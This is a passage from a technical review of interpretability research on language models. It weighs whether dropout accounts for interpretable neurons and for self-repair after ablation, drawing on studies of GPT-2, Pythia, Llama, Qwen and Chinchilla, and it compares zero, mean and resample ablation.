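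The 90% figure is preliminary, and Cammarata stresses that it depends on the weakest activation one counts and how broadly one defines a single job. Alibaba probably trained this model without dropout.

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, made more specific measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. I expect it also has no dropout, if Alibaba kept Qwen3's settings. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the others.

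They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested whether another model could use it. Using the descriptions, the model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because a vague description such as "sports" would often rule out a random passage. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired.

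*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the first of these results. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When that expert is included, the post reports, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The post also reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

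These figures make the ablation result for GPT-2 small even harder to accept. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed more than a third of its neurons, even when the researchers could choose the best ones for each token. In GPT-2 small, Nandan and colleagues kept the same 6% or so for all tokens. The models are different, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

A model that needs few neurons may still have uninterpretable ones. For example, it could use 5% of its neurons on each token while each of those neurons has ten unrelated meanings. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% estimate, which directly concerns what neurons mean.

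### Neurons in Llama

Researchers at Anthropic took a different approach and asked what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. To read the fixed vector w that a neuron writes to the residual stream, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used a tool called the J-lens. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains, the method nudges the stream at some layer and records how the final layer responds. The average response over many texts gives a matrix J, and multiplying by the unembedding matrix U gives

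U J w,

which is the vector's typical effect on the score of each token.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about John the Evangelist. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases because it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

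They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to most other layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons in open models generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

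Arora and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Transluce, tested whether neurons are useful for explaining a particular behaviour. Their experiment on verbs and subjects, described earlier, scored a set of neurons by its faithfulness. They measured how strongly Llama 3.1 8B preferred the right verb form in three conditions: with all its neurons working (m_full), with only the chosen set working (m_set), and with none of them working (m_none). "Not working" means fixed at an average value. Then

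faithfulness = (m_set − m_none) / (m_full − m_none).

If the three preferences are 4.0, 3.9 and 0.5, faithfulness is (3.9 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 97%. The researchers also checked that the preference disappeared when they instead fixed the chosen neurons and left the others working.

Finding the right neurons required a good way to rank them. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect from a gradient, but simplified the calculation by treating parts of the model as constants, such as the number by which SiLU multiplies its input. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores. They needed about as many units with sparse autoencoders, which are trained specifically to find interpretable features.

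The figure of 200 does not conflict with the tens of thousands that inneratom-ai reports. Choosing between "is" and "are" after a simple subject requires far fewer distinctions than predicting arbitrary text, and fixing the other neurons at their averages keeps much of their usual contribution.

Arora and colleagues then asked the Instruct version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. From these they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which makes the 23 a favourable sample, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead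 of its capital.

Meta probably trained Llama 3.1 without dropout, as it did the first Llama. These results are therefore good evidence that a model can develop useful and readable neurons without dropout, although the dropout settings in the Instruct version's later training are less certain.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The least favourable of these figures, 1.7%, comes from work on GPT-2, which was probably trained with dropout, and the most favourable, 90%, comes from a model that was probably trained without it. If interpretable neurons depended on dropout, we would expect the opposite. But the two projects measured different things, so the comparison doesn't show that dropout makes neurons harder to interpret.

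The studies differ partly in how they treated weak activations. A neuron may fire strongly on only one subject and weakly on many others, so a study that looks mainly at strong activations will find fewer meanings. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by arguing that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. That is a reasonable way to decide which activations matter most, but a complete account of the network would have to include the weak ones too.

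Another question is whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or its outputs. The John neuron has two meanings judged by its inputs and one judged by its outputs. Someone who wants to know what the model is about to write can rely on the output, but anyone using the neuron to detect discussions of the Gospels needs to know that it also fires on password cracking.

How well a description fits a neuron also depends on the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's work, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike those in training. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the data set.

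Better tools probably account for part of the gap too. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used can run experiments on a neuron, whereas the 2023 methods relied on a much weaker model. A fair comparison would test GPT-2 and Qwen with the same tools, the same threshold for weak activations and the same definition of a neuron with a single job.

### What else differs between GPT-2, Pythia and Llama

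Even if the studies above had used identical measurements, comparing these model families would not isolate the effect of dropout, because the models also differ in other ways. The table lists the main differences.

| | GPT-2 small and medium | Pythia 160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in pretraining | Probably 0.1 | 0 | Probably 0 |
| Parameters | 124 million and 355 million | About 160 million | 8 billion |
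| Training text | Web pages linked from Reddit | The Pile | About 15 trillion tokens from many sources |
| Activation function | GELU | GELU | SiLU with gating |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Matrices for reading and scoring tokens | One shared matrix | Separate | Separate |
| Position in the text | A learned vector added to the stream | A rotation inside the attention heads | A rotation inside the attention heads |
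| Attention and MLP blocks | One after the other | In parallel | One after the other |

GPT-2 and Pythia are the closest match because they share an activation function and a type of normalisation, but some of their remaining differences could affect the number of universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found a family of neurons in GPT-2 medium that fire according to a token's position in the text. Such neurons may be less useful in Pythia, which never adds a position vector to the residual stream. GPT-2, unlike Pythia, also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens. This could matter because it limits what the embedding can represent, and the neurons that fire on single words seem to extend the embedding.

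Llama also differs from GPT-2 in gating and size. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have allowed models to represent more features while keeping few neurons active at a time. If so, Llama's neurons could be clearer than GPT-2's because of gating rather than the absence of dropout. Llama 3.1 8B is more than 60 times the size of GPT-2 small, and the Gemma 3 results show that the share of neurons a model needs for each token can fall considerably as the model grows.

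Architecture alone can greatly change how many neurons are interpretable. In InceptionV1, an older image network, researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. A difference as large as the one between the GPT-2 and Qwen estimates could therefore arise even if dropout had no effect.

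## Do models trained without dropout still compensate when a component is removed?

Models trained without dropout do compensate for removed components, sometimes completely, so self-repair does not require dropout. Dropout may still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2, but it probably did little to prepare the model for losing a whole head or layer.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* measures GPT-2 small's preference for the right name by the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56. Most of this difference comes from three attention heads called name movers. The researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is right. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected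 the model to fail at the task.

They then searched for the heads that had taken over and called the eight most influential "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four behaved much like ordinary name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two copied the wrong name.

Later work confirms that the backup heads matter as a group, though perhaps not all eight do. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would predict. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) finds the pattern expected of a backup in five of the eight, and notes that the original cutoff for choosing them was arbitrary.

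*Interpretability in the Wild* hypothesizes that the compensation is "caused by the use of dropout during training", which left the model "optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". The paper says that the origin of the compensation needs more work.

Attention dropout is the kind of dropout most likely to make a model compensate for a missing head. The three name mover heads place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. At a dropout rate of 0.1, dropout would remove that attention from at least one of the three heads on 27% of training passes, but from all three on only 0.1%. Training therefore favored having several name movers, but much less strongly favored backup heads that act only when all three are missing.

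### The test on a Chinchilla model

McGrath and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next token.

They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit without passing through any later layer:

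direct effect = a · w / σ,

where a is the layer's output, w holds the weights that turn the residual stream into that token's logit, and σ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. The total effect is the change in the logit when they ablate the layer and let every later layer respond.

They used resample ablation and averaged the results over 15 replacement prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of information they need. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues added up how much the direct effects of all later blocks changed after each ablation.

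Suppose an attention block adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball". If that block is removed, a later attention block might raise its own contribution from 0.5 to 1.2, and a late MLP block that had been lowering the logit by 1.5 might lower it by only 0.8. Each change restores 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0, and the later blocks compensate for 70% of the removed contribution.

McGrath and colleagues report about the same share for the middle layers. They named the increased contribution of later attention blocks the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute much more, while most others hardly changed.

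Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating it to the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how closely compensation tracked the lost effect across prompts, not how much of that effect it restored. Nearly all the compensation at that layer came from MLP blocks that stopped lowering the logit, and hardly any came from attention blocks taking over. The result is therefore strong evidence that self-repair occurs without dropout, though it offers little support for backup heads.

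### Does this disprove the dropout explanation?

McGrath and colleagues write that they "disprove" the dropout hypothesis. Chinchilla compensates despite being trained without dropout, which is enough to refute the claim that self-repair requires it. But the original hypothesis was about GPT-2 small, and self-repair could have several causes, so the Chinchilla result doesn't show how much GPT-2 small would compensate if OpenAI had trained it without dropout. McGrath and colleagues also removed whole attention blocks from a much larger model on a different task.

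An informal check on GPT-Neo, an EleutherAI model with a version about the size of GPT-2 small, suggests that dropout may increase compensation. Arora, in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, said from memory that GPT-Neo was trained without dropout. Arthur Conmy, who helped write *Interpretability in the Wild*, then looked for compensation in the model and reported, in the forum thread *a walkthrough of interpretability in the wild w authors*, an impression that it still occurs without dropout, "just to a lesser extent".

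Conmy's evidence came from text that repeats a random sequence. Three heads in layer 6 seemed harmful, because removing any one of them lowered the loss. After a fourth head was removed, removing those three raised the loss, so they may have been partly replacing it. This is one observation in one model, GPT-Neo, which is unusual in other ways.

Pythia provides a better comparison, because Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested it on the same name task as GPT-2 small. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name until about 0.8 of the logit difference was missing, and then measured how the rest of the model responded:

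| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Restored by weaker suppression | Restored by other heads | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

MLP blocks and the final normalisation account for the rest. A negative loss means the model favoured the right name more strongly than before. "Suppression" refers to heads that lower the score of whatever name the model is about to predict.

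Strong backup behaviour by attention heads can develop without dropout, as it did in the 1B and 1.4B models. In the 1B model, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response. When Gupta and colleagues held that head at its normal output, the model still performed better than before the damage, apparently because the suppressing heads reduced their suppression instead. When they held both kinds of head at normal output, the final loss rose to 0.82, about the full amount removed.

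Compensation weakened in the larger Pythia models, and dropout doesn't seem to prevent this. Meta trained OPT with a dropout rate of 0.1. When Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights in 4 bits, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model they tested to 98% in the 6.7-billion-parameter one. In Pythia it rose from 55% to 91%. OPT-6.7B did compensate substantially when they zeroed the heads instead. The two families differ in much besides dropout, so this comparison could miss a modest effect of dropout, but it is evidence against the idea that training with dropout reliably makes large models self-repairing.

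Self-repair also seems to depend on the task. Gong and colleagues searched for heads that become important only after others are removed. Including these heads improved the account of the circuit in all eight models they tested outside the GPT-2 family. By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no compact backup circuit in any of four models after the main one was removed, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

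### Why would a model compensate at all?

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody removes a model's layers in ordinary use, so the spare capacity seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it might help during training. If updates occasionally broke a component, the breakages would act as a kind of "natural dropout", and the model would benefit from being robust to them. They stress that this is conjecture, and they didn't look for such breakages.

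In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair mechanisms that can be explained without dropout. They ablated single attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on general text, using up to a million tokens per model. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowered the correct token's logit by only 0.2, they counted the self-repair as 0.3. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to avoid measuring mostly noise.

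Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. Heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B also showed self-repair, even though no block comes after them, because that model runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel.

What remains after the last layer is the final normalisation. Heads often write in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing one makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that is left. If S is the original divisor and S′ the one after ablation, the logit changes by

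(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling by normalisation makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide because a few extreme tokens can distort such percentages. This rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation, so it would happen in any model with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, whatever its dropout rate.

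The other mechanism, called anti-erasure, occurs in MLP neurons. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 0.7, the two together add 0.3. Removing the head also removes the signal that triggers the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

A few neurons can do much of the compensating. On more than 40% of the tokens studied in Llama 7B, the strongest compensating neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP block restored at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect. Which neurons compensated varied with the text. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Around 40% of the neurons in the final block also seemed to change slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

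Attention heads can do the same thing. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of GPT-2 small's self-repair on the name task to two heads that normally lower the right name's score. These heads are always active, so they are not spares. The dropout hypothesis is meant to explain spares, so even in GPT-2 there is less for it to explain than the 5% drop suggests.

The backup name movers may not exist only as backups either. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and that they began to copy names on the name task when given the residual stream that the earlier name movers read. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to act leaves a signal that the job is done, which suppresses the others. Removing the first head would also remove its signal, so the others would act. They also observe that some basic heads,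 including those that continue repeated sequences, do not seem to have substitutes. Conmy's GPT-Neo heads were of that kind, which is one more reason to treat that result with caution.

### Compensation without a switch

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much self-repair is constant opposition to a component, which becomes visible when that component is removed. They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for much of the verdict, and varied them gradually instead of simply removing them.

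They described each setting by a number λ. At λ = 1 the core neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. In this range, a later unit's contribution to the right verdict was roughly

E = b + γλ,

where b and γ are constants for that unit. For one Gemma neuron on true statements, b is about −0.33 and γ about −0.73. It lowers the right answer's margin by 1.06 in the intact model, lowers it by 0.33 at the halfway point, and raises it by 0.40 when the core neuron has the opposite value. Someone who compared only the two ends would think that a backup had switched on.

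Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core neuron. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads that could be tested on the name task followed the same rule, all opposing the name movers. One of the two suppressing heads had the strongest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the strongest backup name mover.

The evidence supports a gradual response more strongly than an exactly linear one. Ahmad and colleagues found that a straight line predicted the response at intermediate settings well, but a slightly curved line predicted it better. They also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. One likely reason is that moving a neuron to another natural value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing a head usually does.

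Meta probably trained the Llama model without dropout, so this kind of opposition doesn't require dropout either. Dropout could still have affected how strong the opposition became in GPT-2.

### Is ablation familiar to a model trained with dropout?

Dropout is unlikely to have accustomed GPT-2 to losing a whole component, so it probably doesn't make zero ablation a fairer test of GPT-2 than of Pythia. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the mask removes about 77 of the 768 coordinates in a GPT-2 small block's output at a time, and usually between 60 and 93. Zero ablation of the block removes all 768, and the chance that dropout removes even half of them is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

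The masked output also points in a very similar direction to the full output. If all the coordinates are about the same size, the cosine similarity between the two is about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Zero ablation replaces the whole output with zeros, and a zero vector has no direction.

Residual dropout never removes an individual head or MLP neuron. Attention dropout comes closer, but it removes a head's entire output only if the mask covers every position the head can attend to. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the probability of this is 1 in 10 at the first token, where there is only one position, and 10⁻¹⁵ at the fifteenth.

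Other training methods do expose models to ablation. *UniDrop* (2021) describes DropHead and HeadMask, which remove entire attention heads during training to stop a few from dominating, and LayerDrop, which removes entire layers. Elhoushi and colleagues' skipped-layer test shows that training with the same kind of damage the model is later tested on can make a large difference.

Among the older models, the original T5 is the main one whose dropout set individual MLP neurons to zero. But zero may be a common value for a neuron even without dropout, because ReLU and GELU both give zero or almost zero for strongly negative inputs. Zeroing a usually inactive neuron therefore gives it a value it often has, though perhaps on text where it would normally be active. This comes from the activation function, so it applies to Pythia as much as to GPT-2.

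### Choosing between zero, mean and resample ablation

McGrath and colleagues say zero ablation is typically out of distribution for models trained without layer dropout or stochastic depth. GPT-2 is not known to have been trained with either, so its probable use of dropout is not a good reason to choose zero ablation for its heads or layers.

Zero ablation also tends to change the length of the residual stream more than resample or mean ablation does. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia 160M and found that LayerNorm enlarged the remaining signal on 91% of the tokens they studied when they used resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a head in the same model's last layer could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been helping. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed.

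Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output, but the result depends on the text used for the average. That constant part mattered a lot for Nazari and colleagues' outlier coordinate. *Interpretability in the Wild* averaged over sentences with three different names because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name appears twice. An average can also be a value that never occurs, such as a mean of 0 for an output that is always either 5 or −5.

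Resample ablation uses only values that the component actually produces, but it adds noise because each replacement brings in information from an unrelated text. McGrath and colleagues found that the results varied a lot between replacement prompts, so a single prompt would not have been enough.

Ahmad and colleagues show that all three methods can disturb a component by very different amounts on different prompts. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. On a scale where λ = 1 is the neuron's original value and λ = −1 is its value for the counterpart, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 for the true statement, which is past the value for the false one. For the false statement it gives λ = 2, which strengthens the neuron's original signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation avoids this on average but not for every pair. For two of GPT-2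 small's name mover heads, they found that mean ablation fell outside the natural range on this scale for 8% of sentence pairs with one head and 40% with the other.

A researcher comparing self-repair in GPT-2 and Pythia should replace the removed component's output in the same way in both models, preferably by resampling, and measure both direct and total effects. If a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, the model probably compensates for its removal, while a component with small effects of both kinds may not matter.

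### Most of the evidence is about heads and layers

Nearly all of these experiments removed attention heads or whole attention blocks. Rushing and Nanda studied individual neurons, but only as parts that respond when a head is removed. The ablations of universal neurons in GPT-2 small removed about 2,000 neurons together, so they can't show what happens when a single neuron is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model compensates for the loss of a single neuron. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they gave one neuron the value it would have for the opposite statement and let the rest of the model respond. The model's combined margin for the right answers on a true statement and its false counterpart fell from 7.78 to 3.67, so any compensation was not enough to hide the neuron's importance. However, they had picked an unusually important neuron, and replacing its value with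 a misleading one is a harsher test than removing it.
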